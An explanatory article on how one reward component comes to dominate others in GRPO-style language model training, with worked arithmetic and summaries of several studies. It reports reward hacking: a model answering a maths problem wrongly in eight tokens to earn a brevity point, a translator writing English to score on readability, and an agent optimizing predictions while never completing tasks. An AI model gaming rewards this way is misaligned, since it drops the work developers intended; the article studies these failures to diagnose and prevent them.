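# When One Reward Dominates the Others in Language Model Training

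## How several rewards become one training signal

Developers of large language models usually finish training with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more likely. Developers rarely want only one thing from an answer. A maths answer, for example, should be correct, readable, harmless, laid out as expected and of reasonable length. So they write several scoring procedures, multiply each score by a weight and add the results into a single number. Each separate score is a reward component. Sometimes one component determines nearly every adjustment, whatever weights the developers chose, and the model improves on that component while the others stall or decline.

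In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with one point for a correct answer and one point for an answer shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). When asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21, the resulting model answered 1 in eight tokens. The same model trained on correctness alone worked the problem out in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. Each reward measured what its designers intended, and the failure came from adding them together.

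### From a score to an adjustment

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. During reinforcement learning, the model samples complete answers, called rollouts, from these probabilities. Each rollout then receives a number, its reward, usually once and at the end. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, separate two traditions by where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a neural network trained on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a program that checks the answer against a known result or a set of tests.

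The quantity to raise is the average reward over all the answers the model might write: the sum, over every answer y, of p(y) · R(y), where p is the answer's probability and R its reward. A change in the model's parameters changes p and leaves R alone. The gradient of the average (the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest) is therefore the sum of ∇p(y) · R(y). Since ∇p equals p · ∇log p, this turns into something that rollouts can estimate:

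∇J = average over sampled answers of R(y) · ∇log p(y)

This is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model being trained. The factor ∇log p(y) is the direction that makes answer y more likely, and the reward sets how hard to push in that direction. The formula doesn't include the derivative of R, so a reward can come from anything that returns a number, such as a neural network, a unit test or a token count. This is a large part of why it is so easy to add another component.

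The raw estimate is noisy. If two rollouts receive rewards of 100 and 101, the formula pushes both up strongly, and the one-point difference has little effect. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline b, a reference level that does not depend on which answer the model gave. The extra term, the sum of p(y) · b · ∇log p(y), equals b times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always one, so its gradient is zero. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a baseline can therefore reduce the noise without changing the expected gradient. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets the strength of the push.

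Algorithms differ mostly in where they get the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples many answers to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and uses their own average. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around that average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

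Every token of rollout i gets the same advantage Aᵢ. If a rollout is perfectly formatted but its derivation is wrong, the update therefore pushes the probabilities of all its tokens up or down together, without distinguishing the tokens that earned the format point from those that lost the correctness point.

Implementations differ in how they calculate the group standard deviation in the denominator. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, and that a small constant usually prevents division by zero. For two rollouts with rewards 0 and 1, averaging the squared deviations over both rollouts gives advantages of −1 and +1, while dividing their sum by one less than the number of rollouts gives −0.71 and +0.71. The choice rescales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it never changes which rollout has the highest advantage.

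Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, gets its baseline from a value function, an additional network that predicts at each token the reward still to come. This network is typically about as large as the model itself. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward, and it can differ from token to token. Many implementations then whiten the advantages by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation across all prompts in the batch, whereas GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Both algorithms also clip updates, which means they stop pushing a token once its probability has moved a set fraction in the intended direction. Clipping limits the step but doesn't change the sign of the advantage. Neither algorithm can detect when the combined reward ranks a wrong answer above a right one.

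### The usual components and their scales

A verifier is a program that checks an answer and returns pass or fail. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's reasoning model, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 or −1 for an incorrect one. Many projects use other values. *FEVO* (2025), which trains models for financial reasoning, gives 2 for a correct answer and −1.5 for an incorrect one. *MAGE* (2026), which trains agents on games and other multi-step tasks, gives 10 for success and −10 for failure. Correctness scores can also have more than two values. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored calls to external tools from −3 to 3 according to how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter contents matched the reference.

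Format checks test whether the reasoning and the final answer sit inside the required tags. The survey's usual values are again 1 for compliance and 0 or −1 for a violation, but the weight of format relative to correctness varies a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave accuracy and format equal weight. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) set the format bonus at 0.1 and the reward for correctness at 1.0, so a wrong answer in the required format earns 0.1 and a correct answer in the wrong format earns 1.0. When the format is wrong, *FEVO* deducts 2 and does not check the answer.

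Length rewards take several forms. The brevity reward of Li and colleagues gives one point to answers below 200 tokens and nothing to those above. In *MAGE* the penalty stays at zero until the answer reaches half the maximum length, then rises linearly to 1. The length reward in *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) peaks at a target length and is zero for answers more than twice that length. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning model, describes a soft penalty that begins as an answer nears the hard cutoff. It also describes a bonus of 0.1 when the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language.

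A reward model's scores have no standard range. The model is a neural network trained on pairs of answers in which a person or another AI system preferred one to the other, and training adjusts only the difference between the two scores. Adding 50 to every score would fit the preferences equally well, so the zero point is arbitrary, and nothing sets an upper or lower limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method based on the premise that only the rank order of such scores is reliable, because a gap of 0.6 may reflect a real difference in quality among some answers and mean nothing among others. Developers who add a reward model's score to a verifier's are therefore adding a number of unknown scale to one that is either 0 or 1.

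The safety penalty is a deduction for answers that a classifier or a second learned model flags as harmful. Developers choose its size. If the penalty comes straight from a learned model's score, its scale is as arbitrary as any other reward model's.

### Adding them up

The combined reward of a rollout is the weighted sum

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is a component and each w its stated weight, the coefficient that the designers put on it. GRPO then computes the advantage from R alone. Some information is lost at once. With equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both score 1 and get the same advantage, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*.

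The advantages also don't depend on the level of the rewards. Adding a constant c to the reward of every rollout in a group raises the group mean by c, so each difference Rᵢ − mean stays the same. The standard deviation depends only on those differences, so it and the advantages don't change either. A reward component that gives every rollout in a group the same value is such a constant. If all of them earn the format point, the format reward contributes nothing to that group's update, however large its weight.

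Only the differences between rollouts count, so design choices that look minor can have large effects. If a developer decides to punish wrong answers by changing the verifier's values from 1 and 0 to 1 and −1, the gap between right and wrong grows from 1 to 2, which in GRPO is exactly equivalent to doubling the verifier's weight. In *MAGE*, success and failure differ by 20 points, while the whole length penalty is at most 1 and an invalid action subtracts 0.5. The length of the answers can therefore hardly affect how a winning rollout compares with a losing one.

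Multiplying the entire sum by ten also changes nothing in GRPO, since the numerator and the denominator both grow tenfold. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation. In those, adding a constant to every reward still has no effect, but scaling the whole reward acts like raising or lowering the learning rate. In either version, multiplying one component by ten while the others stay the same changes the balance between them.

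A component can come to dominate this sum by three routes:

- Range: its possible values lie further apart than those of the others, as with a correctness score from −3 to 3 beside a format score of 0 or 1.
- Variance: its values actually spread more from rollout to rollout within a group, which raises its effective weight, the share of the variation in the combined reward that it accounts for.
- Early saturation: it is so easy that nearly every rollout earns its maximum before the harder components have improved, and by then the model may have settled on a habit, like the eight-token guess, that forfeits the rest.

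A reward component's range affects training only through its variance within a group. A verifier that gives 100 for a correct answer has no influence on a group in which every answer is wrong. Early saturation can happen even between components of the same size, as it did with the two one-point rewards in the remainder problem. Liu and colleagues report that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the assigned weights. They saw this even with their method, per-component normalization, which puts every component on the same scale within the group before adding them.

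### Four rollouts for one prompt

In a made-up example of the arithmetic, one prompt, such as a maths problem, has a group of four rollouts. A verifier, a reward model and a format check each score every rollout, and each of these three components has a weight of 1. Groups this small occur in practice; Wang, Chen and colleagues used four rollouts per prompt in their maths experiments.

| Rollout | Verifier | Reward model | Format | Plain sum | GRPO advantage |
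|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1.52 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.17 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | +0.51 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | +1.18 |

A is correct and properly formatted, but the reward model scores it poorly, perhaps because it is curt. D is wrong and badly formatted, yet it gets the highest reward model score. The sums are 0, 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 2.25, a variance of 2.19 and a standard deviation of about 1.48. The last column is each sum minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.

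D, which fails both checks that have a definite answer, gets the strongest push upward, and A gets the strongest push downward. With the verifier alone, A and B would have had an advantage of +1 and C and D an advantage of −1, so adding the other two components reversed the sign for all four rollouts. The reward model's scores span six points here, while the other two components span one each, and the sum ranks the rollouts in the same order as the reward model.

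Adding a constant to the reward model's scores does not help. If a developer adds 2 to every score to get rid of the negative number in A's row, the sums become 2, 4, 5 and 6. The mean rises by the same amount, to 4.25, so the advantages do not change.

Doubling the verifier's weight gives sums of 1, 3, 3 and 4. D still leads, and the correct B only ties the wrong C. For both correct answers to beat both wrong ones, A has to overtake D. With a weight of w on the verifier, A scores w − 1 and D scores 4, so w must be greater than 5. That threshold is D's six-point lead over A on the reward model, minus A's one-point advantage on format. It applies only to this group of answers. The reward model gap might be two points or twelve on the next prompt, and the developers have to choose the weight before they know the gap.

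## Why the reward that varies most has the most influence

In the four-rollout group, the reward model outweighed the other two components even though all three had the same stated weight.

### The effective weight

Within a group, the variance of the combined reward R is the average of (R − mean of R) × (R − mean of R). R is a weighted sum, so the first factor splits into one piece per component. Multiplying a piece by the second factor and averaging over the group gives a covariance, a number that is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. So

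Var(R) = Cov(w₁r₁, R) + Cov(w₂r₂, R) + … + Cov(wₙrₙ, R)

Dividing both sides by Var(R) gives shares that add up to 1. The share of component i is its effective weight:

eᵢ = Cov(wᵢrᵢ, R) / Var(R)

In the four-rollout group, the verifier's rewards deviate from their mean by 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The sums deviate from their mean by −2.25, −0.25, 0.75 and 1.75. Multiplying these deviations pairwise and averaging gives −0.625, and dividing by the sum's variance of 2.19 gives −0.29.

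| Component | Scores of A, B, C, D | Standard deviation | Covariance with the sum | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| Reward model | −2, 0, 2, 4 | 2.24 | 3.25 | 1.49 |
| Format | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.43 | −0.44 | −0.20 |

Training tends to lower a component whose share is below 0, while a component whose share is above 1 contributes more than the whole gain in combined reward. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each rollout by 1 + 0.1 × its advantage, so that D's probability rises by about 12% and A's falls by about 15%. The average reward model score then rises from 1.00 to 1.22, but the chance of a correct answer drops from 50% to about 46%, and the chance of a correct format from 75% to about 72%. The combined reward rises by 0.148, of which the reward model contributes 0.220, the verifier −0.042 and the format check −0.030.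 These contributions are in the same proportions as the effective weights. A real update changes parameters that all answers share, so it doesn't follow this rule exactly, but a negative effective weight is still a warning that training is pushing that component down.

The covariance of a component with the sum contains the component's own variance plus its covariances with all the others. If the components are uncorrelated, only the variances remain:

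eᵢ = wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ²)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of component i within the group. The stated weight and the standard deviation appear only as a product, so doubling either one quadruples the component's term in the formula. The verifier and the reward model have variances of 0.25 and 5, so even without any correlation the reward model would have twenty times the verifier's effective weight. The verifier's standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 as long as it pays 0 or 1, whereas a reward model's has no upper limit.

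When components are correlated, how the variance of their total is divided among them is partly a convention. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows geometrically that a component's unique contribution to that variance is unambiguous only if the components are uncorrelated. The effective weight gives each of two correlated components half of the variance that their covariance adds or removes.

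### An old problem in exams and league tables

Test designers met this problem decades ago. They call the stated weight the nominal weight, as distinct from the effective weight. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013), a study of composite indicators such as the Human Development Index, credits the psychometricians Stanley and Wang with introducing the effective weight in 1968. Its example is a university dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration, intending the three to count equally. If the variances are 7, 1 and 1 and the scores are uncorrelated, publications supply seven ninths of the variation in the average, and this share is their effective weight. Standardizing the scores removes that imbalance but not the effect of correlation. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, their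 effective weights are 0.39 each, against 0.23 for publications.

Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices and found that the declared importance of an indicator often differed greatly from its actual influence. In many cases, correlations in the data meant that no set of non-negative weights could have produced the declared importance. They also argue that the effective weight isn't a proper share of the variance, since it can be negative. They prefer a measure that can't be, the fraction by which the index's variance would fall, on average, if one indicator were held fixed. Their objection is fair for an index, but the sign is worth keeping in training because it shows developers which way a component is likely to move.

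Arguably, nothing has gone wrong when one reward dominates. The weights set an exchange rate between rewards, so with weights of 1 and 1, one point from the reward model counts as much as one point from the verifier. GRPO applies that rate within each group. The preprint *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the weights are meant for the raw rewards, correlation between the rewards needs no correction, and summing before normalizing, as GRPO does, follows the weights as written. On this view, one reward dominates because the weights developers wrote don't match the influence they intended. Few developers who write "1.0 × correctness + 1.0 × quality" have checked how many quality points separate a good answer from a bad one.

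### The correlation theorem

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express the same fact as a correlation, a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. They take the plain sum of the components, without stated weights. Their Theorem 1 gives the correlation between component i and the GRPO advantage A:

Corr(rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the summed reward R, and Xᵢ is the total of component i's covariances with the other components. The advantage A is R minus its group mean, divided by a positive number. Neither step changes a correlation, so Corr(rᵢ, A) equals Corr(rᵢ, R). The numerator of Corr(rᵢ, R) is component i's covariance with R, which is σᵢ² + Xᵢ.

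If the components are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ. Ichihara and colleagues describe the theorem in words as this ratio, which is accurate only in the uncorrelated case. In the four-rollout group, the correlations with the advantage are 0.98 for the reward model, −0.85 for the verifier and −0.68 for the format check. The ratio cannot produce the two negative values, because standard deviations are never negative.

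The theorem assumes an unlimited number of rollouts. In a real group, the same formula holds with the group's own variances and covariances, so its value changes from one prompt to the next. It also holds for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that division doesn't affect the correlation.

To illustrate the theorem, Ichihara and colleagues drew two rewards from normal distributions with the same mean of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The GRPO advantages followed the more variable reward almost entirely. If the draws are independent, the formula gives correlations of 0.98 for the more variable reward and 0.20 for the other, and effective weights of 96% and 4%. Their remedy, MO-GRPO, uses per-component normalization, which gives uncorrelated rewards equal correlations with the advantage.

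### A test with noisy rewards

Ichihara and colleagues' first learning experiment was a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average depends on the arm. There were 50 arms and three rewards. All three rewards centred on the chosen arm's average value, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. The researchers also subtracted a tenth of the noisiest reward from the middle one, so that those two were negatively correlated. The learner sampled eight arms at each of 5,000 steps, in five runs with different random seeds. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO improved all three and reached a better total sooner.

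The same arm is best under all three rewards, so the learner had no trade-off to make, but the rewards differ in how clearly they distinguish that arm from the others. If the learner picks arms evenly, as it roughly does at the start, differences between arms make up about 9% of the variance of the summed reward, and the rest is noise. For the least noisy reward alone, they make up 99%. The bandit therefore shows that a noisy component can obscure a precise one, but not that a model will sacrifice one goal for another.

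### Translations that stopped being Japanese

The translation experiments come closer to that. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about three billion parameters to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, using two rewards: BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference, and jReadability, which estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. They then had GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, judge the translations against those of the untrained model. Each cell below gives BLEURT, then jReadability, then the share of comparisons the trained model won.

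| Model | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66 / 0.70 / 50.0% | 0.62 / 0.86 / 66.0% | 0.67 / 0.73 / 68.4% | 0.69 / 0.76 / 76.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67 / 0.66 / 50.0% | 0.65 / 0.74 / 53.0% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 69.6% | 0.67 / 0.67 / 88.8% |
| Llama | 0.65 / 0.67 / 50.0% | 0.60 / 0.90 / 35.6% | 0.63 / 0.77 / 42.6% | 0.66 / 0.69 / 68.8% |

In all three GRPO runs, readability rose and accuracy fell. Throughout the Sarashina run, jReadability had a higher standard deviation than BLEURT, which is consistent with the theorem. The effect was strongest in Llama, which first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. For one sentence about technology and working from home, it returned a simplified English paraphrase of the first half, which scored 0.99 on readability and 0.57 on BLEURT.

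The judge's figures deserve some caution. After MO-GRPO training, Qwen beat its untrained version in 88.8% of comparisons, although its BLEURT score was unchanged and its readability score changed by 0.01. The judge must have responded to something that neither metric measures. Ichihara and colleagues ran no human evaluation and reported no error bars for the translation results.

English-to-Chinese runs with a different readability metric, TRank, gave similar results for Llama. Accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.62 with GRPO and to 0.60 with Dr. GRPO, and the judge preferred the trained model in 33.2% and 28.3% of comparisons, respectively. With MO-GRPO, accuracy rose to 0.71 and the win rate was 71.7%. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised that to 68.7% and Dr. GRPO to 70.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%.

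Ichihara and colleagues then closed the loophole by giving every non-Chinese output a very bad readability score. The share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% with GRPO and Dr. GRPO and to 0.6% with MO-GRPO. The judge's win rates were 71.5% for GRPO, 69.6% for Dr. GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Most of the damage in the Chinese runs thus required both a readability metric that rewarded the wrong language and a spread in its scores large enough to make that reward outweigh a correct translation, and fixing either fault was nearly enough to prevent it.

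The theorem gives Dr. GRPO the same correlations as GRPO, yet in Japanese it did less harm, likely because it takes smaller steps. On the test sentences, jReadability has a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the spread within a group is similar, dividing by it, as GRPO does, makes every advantage about five times larger, and the model moves further from where it started. Llama's TRank scores have a standard deviation of 1 or more in most kinds of text, so the division changes little, and there Dr. GRPO did as badly as GRPO.

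A third experiment fits this explanation. The task was following general instructions, and the rewards were a reward model's score and a score between 0 and 1 for closeness to a reference length. This time Dr. GRPO moved further than GRPO, raising Qwen's reward model score from 5.55 to 6.24 and lowering its length score from 0.42 to 0.34, while GRPO reached 5.81 and 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where the model began. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two rewards conflict, but a run that learned very little would look the same.

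In the Japanese runs, readability dominated accuracy more as group size increased. With two rollouts per prompt, GRPO scored 0.67 on accuracy and 0.77 on readability. With six, it scored 0.64 and 0.87, while MO-GRPO's scores barely changed. The effect was weaker in larger models. GRPO left the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen unchanged at 0.68 and lowered that of an eight-billion-parameter Llama from 0.59 to 0.57.

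In another variant, Ichihara and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training using fixed means and standard deviations, which they had measured on older translation data. This also prevented the collapse into readability, with results slightly below MO-GRPO's. Giving the rewards a sensible relative scale appears to be what matters, however developers do it.

### Three kinds of variance

A component's scores can vary for three different reasons, and only variation within a group enters a GRPO advantage.

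Some prompts score higher than others whatever the model writes. In the WMT-24 test data, Llama's Japanese translations of news had an average readability of 0.43, against 0.74 for social media posts. This gap of 0.31 has no effect on the advantages in GRPO, which compares a news translation only with the other translations of the same sentence in its group. A component that varied widely over the whole dataset but was constant within every group would have an effective weight of zero. Methods that normalize over the whole batch, such as the one Olaleye and colleagues propose, do include differences between prompts.

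Variation within a group is the spread in a component's scores among answers to one prompt. The σ in the formulas above is this spread, and it is the value to compare between components.

Noise is variation that has nothing to do with the answer. A language model acting as judge may score the same text 6 and then 8, and a program's running time changes from run to run. Noise adds to the spread of rewards within a group, and GRPO can't separate it from real differences in quality. On average it doesn't push the model in any direction, because it favours good and bad answers equally often, but it still takes up effective weight. Adding a component of pure noise with a standard deviation of 10 to a verifier with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the verifier's correlation with the advantage from 1 to 0.05. The expected push towards correct answers becomes twenty times weaker, and the updates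 are mostly random.

Exam statisticians have long separated variance in students' ability from variance due to measurement error. Brennan's *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (2016) works through an illustrative exam with 100 multiple-choice questions, worth 60% of the score range, and four free-response questions, worth 40%. The free-response part accounts for 42% of the variance in students' underlying ability scores, close to its stated weight. But it accounts for 68% of the error variance, because four questions marked out of ten measure a student less reliably than a hundred short ones. A single effective weight computed from observed scores combines both kinds of variance.

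### When components cancel

The spread of the combined reward is also the number that GRPO divides by. It contains every covariance between components, as Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, set out:

Var(R) = sum of the component variances + 2 × sum of the covariances between pairs

Any stated weights are already multiplied in. All rollouts in a group share this denominator, so it affects only how strongly the whole group pushes the model. A component with a large spread determines most of the denominator. In a worked example by Hu and colleagues, a group has two closely correlated rewards and a third with a variance of 14.17. The variance of the sum is 15.55, so the third reward's own variance makes up 91% of it.

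Negative covariances between the component rewards make the denominator smaller. In the four-rollout group, the component variances add up to 5.44, but the reward model's score tends to be lower when the verifier and format-check scores are higher, so the variance of the sum is only 2.19. The standard deviation is therefore 1.48 instead of 2.33, which makes every advantage about 1.6 times larger than it would be if the components were uncorrelated and the centred sums were the same.

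The extreme case occurs when the differences in two rewards nearly cancel. Suppose one reward for detail gives four rollouts 0, 1, 2 and 3, and one for brevity gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0.01. The sums are 3, 3, 3 and 3.01. After division by a standard deviation of 0.0043, the last rollout's advantage is +1.73, while the other three get −0.58. A verifier that marked only the last rollout correct would produce the same advantages. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, give this amplification of noise as one reason for normalizing each reward separately. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator helps only if it is comparable with the standard deviation. Olaleye and colleagues use 0.0001, which would make almost no difference here.

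Positive correlation between rewards increases the denominator and raises the effective weights of the components that move together. In the tool-calling runs of Olaleye and colleagues, the format, length and structure rewards were zero whenever the answer wasn't accurate, so they were correlated with accuracy. Olaleye and colleagues rescaled all the rewards to equal variance over the batch and calculated that covariances between rewards made up 34% of the variance of the weighted sum with two rewards and 57% with four. These figures come from one model of 1.5 billion parameters.

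### Reading domination from training logs

Most training programs already record the average of each reward component, but these averages show domination only after one component has climbed and another has started to fall. Three other quantities show it earlier, and all of them can be calculated from scores the program already has.

The first number to record is each component's standard deviation within a group, multiplied by its stated weight and averaged over the groups in the step. A standard deviation over the whole batch is unsuitable because it includes differences between prompts. If one component's number is several times larger than the others, that component probably controls the updates. A number near zero means the component currently has no effect, either because nearly all rollouts earn its maximum or because nearly all of them fail.

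The effective weight adds the covariances with their signs, and it is unstable when computed for a single group. In the example of detail and brevity, the two effective weights are 200 and −199 because the variance in the denominator is almost zero. Summing the covariances and the variances over all groups before dividing avoids this. However, GRPO gives each group its own denominator, so a group with a tiny variance affects training more than the pooled figure suggests. Also recording the standard deviation of the combined reward for each group will expose such groups.

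The correlation of each component with the advantage shows which components the updates favour, but it can mislead on its own. Suppose a format bonus with a stated weight of 0.01 happens to go to the same answers that the reward model scores highly. The bonus will correlate strongly with the advantage, but its effective weight will be close to zero because it contributes almost nothing to the advantage.

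A component with a large effective weight whose average never improves is probably noisy. Scoring a few hundred stored rollouts a second time shows whether it is. If the two scores for the same answer differ about as much as the scores of different answers in a group, the component is adding mostly noise. An effective weight that stays negative over many steps is a reason to read the answers. In the Japanese runs, reading a handful of outputs would have been enough to see that the model was writing in English.

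## When every answer gets the same main reward, a minor one takes over

The verifier often gives every rollout in a group the same result. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, all four rollouts in a group of four will be wrong about 66% of the time, and they will all be correct just as often if it solves the problem nine times in ten. The verifier contributes nothing to the update in such a group, so a second reward component alone determines the advantages, however small its weight.

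### Why a smaller coefficient does not help

Suppose four rollouts all fail a maths problem and receive style bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The mean is 0.015 and the standard deviation is about 0.011, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Bonuses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would give the same advantages, because the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation would both be a hundred times larger.

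In general, let the reward of rollout i be C + λsᵢ, where C is the main reward that all the rollouts share, s is the minor component and λ is its coefficient. Subtracting the group mean removes C, and dividing by the standard deviation removes λ:

Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

Only the small constant in the denominator limits this effect. At a common setting of 0.000001, the coefficient on scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would have to fall to about one millionth before the advantages halved.

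The same bonus has little effect in a group that mixes correct and incorrect answers. If the first and third rollouts had been correct, the advantages would have been 0.98, −1.02, 1.02 and −0.98, each about 0.02 away from its value under the verifier reward alone. A developer who tunes the bonus coefficient by looking at mixed groups will therefore see the bonus as a harmless tiebreaker.

### The dark room experiments

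*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, reports what happens when a minor reward takes over in this way. The study covers 74 training arms, and Wang committed digests of the predictions to a public file before the runs finished. Most runs used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a household task. The agent receives 10 for success and 0 for failure, and loses 0.1 for each invalid action.

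At every step the model, usually Qwen3-4B, also had to predict features of what it would observe next, such as its location. A program scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the model received 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step. Over an episode these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the prediction reward can change an episode's total by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

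The model succeeded in 49.5% of its last validation episodes without the prediction reward and 1.0% with it. With the reward, success climbed to 34.4% at training step 25, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. By the end the predictions were perfectly accurate, but every episode ran to the 50-step limit without completing the task. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't retreat to a dark room.

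ALFWorld is hard enough that often every rollout in a group fails. The prediction reward then favours rollouts that stay in predictable states, so the model explores less, succeeds less often, and produces more all-fail groups. In a run with eight rollouts per group, the share of all-fail groups rose from roughly half to 100%. Larger groups did not prevent the collapse, as success reached zero at step 135 with groups of eight and at step 80 with groups of sixteen.

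Wang's Proposition 1 is the cancellation above with the penalty for invalid actions included. It holds only if the prediction reward varies much more within the group than the penalties do, and much more than the small constant. The coefficient λ then drops out. If the penalties vary much more than the prediction reward, they determine the advantages instead, and λ again has no effect. The coefficient matters only when the prediction reward and the penalties vary by similar amounts.

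To test this, Wang trained with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages in all-fail groups reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, and all three runs collapsed, with final success rates of 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%. Four values can't produce z-scores above about 1.7, but the training software normalized over every step of the four episodes together, up to 200 values, which allows z-scores of about 14. The limit of 0.1 on an episode's total gave no protection because the normalization used only the rewards of single steps.

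The flat result fits the proposition but doesn't show that its condition held. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty for one invalid action is ten times the largest reward for a single prediction, so the penalties may have supplied much of the variation. Wang logged only batch averages and could not separate the penalties from the prediction rewards. The baseline runs had the same penalty and the same division, and none of them collapsed, which is evidence that the prediction reward caused the collapse.

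Removing only the division by the standard deviation raised final success from 1.0% to 51.6%. In a separate evaluation on 140 games, this run scored 52.9%, against 40.7% to 48.6% for three baseline runs. A run with neither the division nor the prediction reward scored 57.9%. The change therefore made the prediction reward harmless, but there is no sign that the reward was useful.

Other changes to the setup helped less, or showed what the collapse depends on:

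| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the division, discard all-fail groups | 39.6% success, with 23–77% of samples discarded at each step |
| Normalize the prediction reward separately and cap its contribution | No collapse, but 27.9% and 32.1% in the 140-game evaluation, against 42.9% and 40.7% for the matching baselines |
| Replace the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance | 23.4% success, no collapse |
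| Fade the prediction reward out before success starts to decline | 40.1% success |

Amplified random noise slowed the model down, but only a reward that the model could raise by changing its behaviour drove success to zero. Wang also tried the prediction reward with other algorithms, in a single run each. GiGPO, which compares individual steps but still divides by a group's standard deviation, collapsed. PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ did not. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others without dividing by a standard deviation, and REINFORCE++ whitens over the whole batch.

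No model recovered after the collapse, whatever Wang tried. When the coefficient faded to zero too late, the model did not recover in the last 30 or so steps, even though almost no prediction reward was left. Removing the division 70 steps after the collapse shrank the advantages to about 0.1, but success stayed at zero in all eleven later checks. This is expected if no rollout ever succeeds, because training then has no success to reinforce.

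That makes early detection valuable, and Wang proposes a rule that raises an alarm when the entropy of the model's outputs (a measure of how varied they are) has declined, prediction accuracy is at least 0.95 and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set these thresholds on four collapsed runs and then applied the rule to three others, where the alarm came 73, 53 and 13 steps before the collapse. It gave at most one false alarm in eleven runs that stayed healthy during training. But three collapses are few, and the thresholds are specific to this reward and this kind of task. In the main run, about 40 steps passed between the start of the decline and zero success, so a warning 13 steps ahead might come too late to act on. The minor reward's share of the variation within groups would be a more general monitor, but Wang's software did not record it, though it could have.

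A minor reward can take over even when the main rewards in a group are not all the same. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the main reward is a score between 0 and 1, and no group consists entirely of outright failures. The prediction reward still cut success from 60.4% to 1.0% in a small version of the shop, and removing the division restored it to 59.4%. In the full version, training kept up with the baseline for about 60 steps and then collapsed.

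Most of these results come from one run each, on one family of models, with a quarter of the usual training budget. Validation used 32 episodes, so a single reading can be off by nearly nine points. The fall from about 50% to zero is far larger than that and recurred in 11 runs. The differences among the partial remedies are less certain. Several of Wang's registered predictions failed, including one that larger models would collapse later, since the 8-billion-parameter model reached zero before the 4-billion one.

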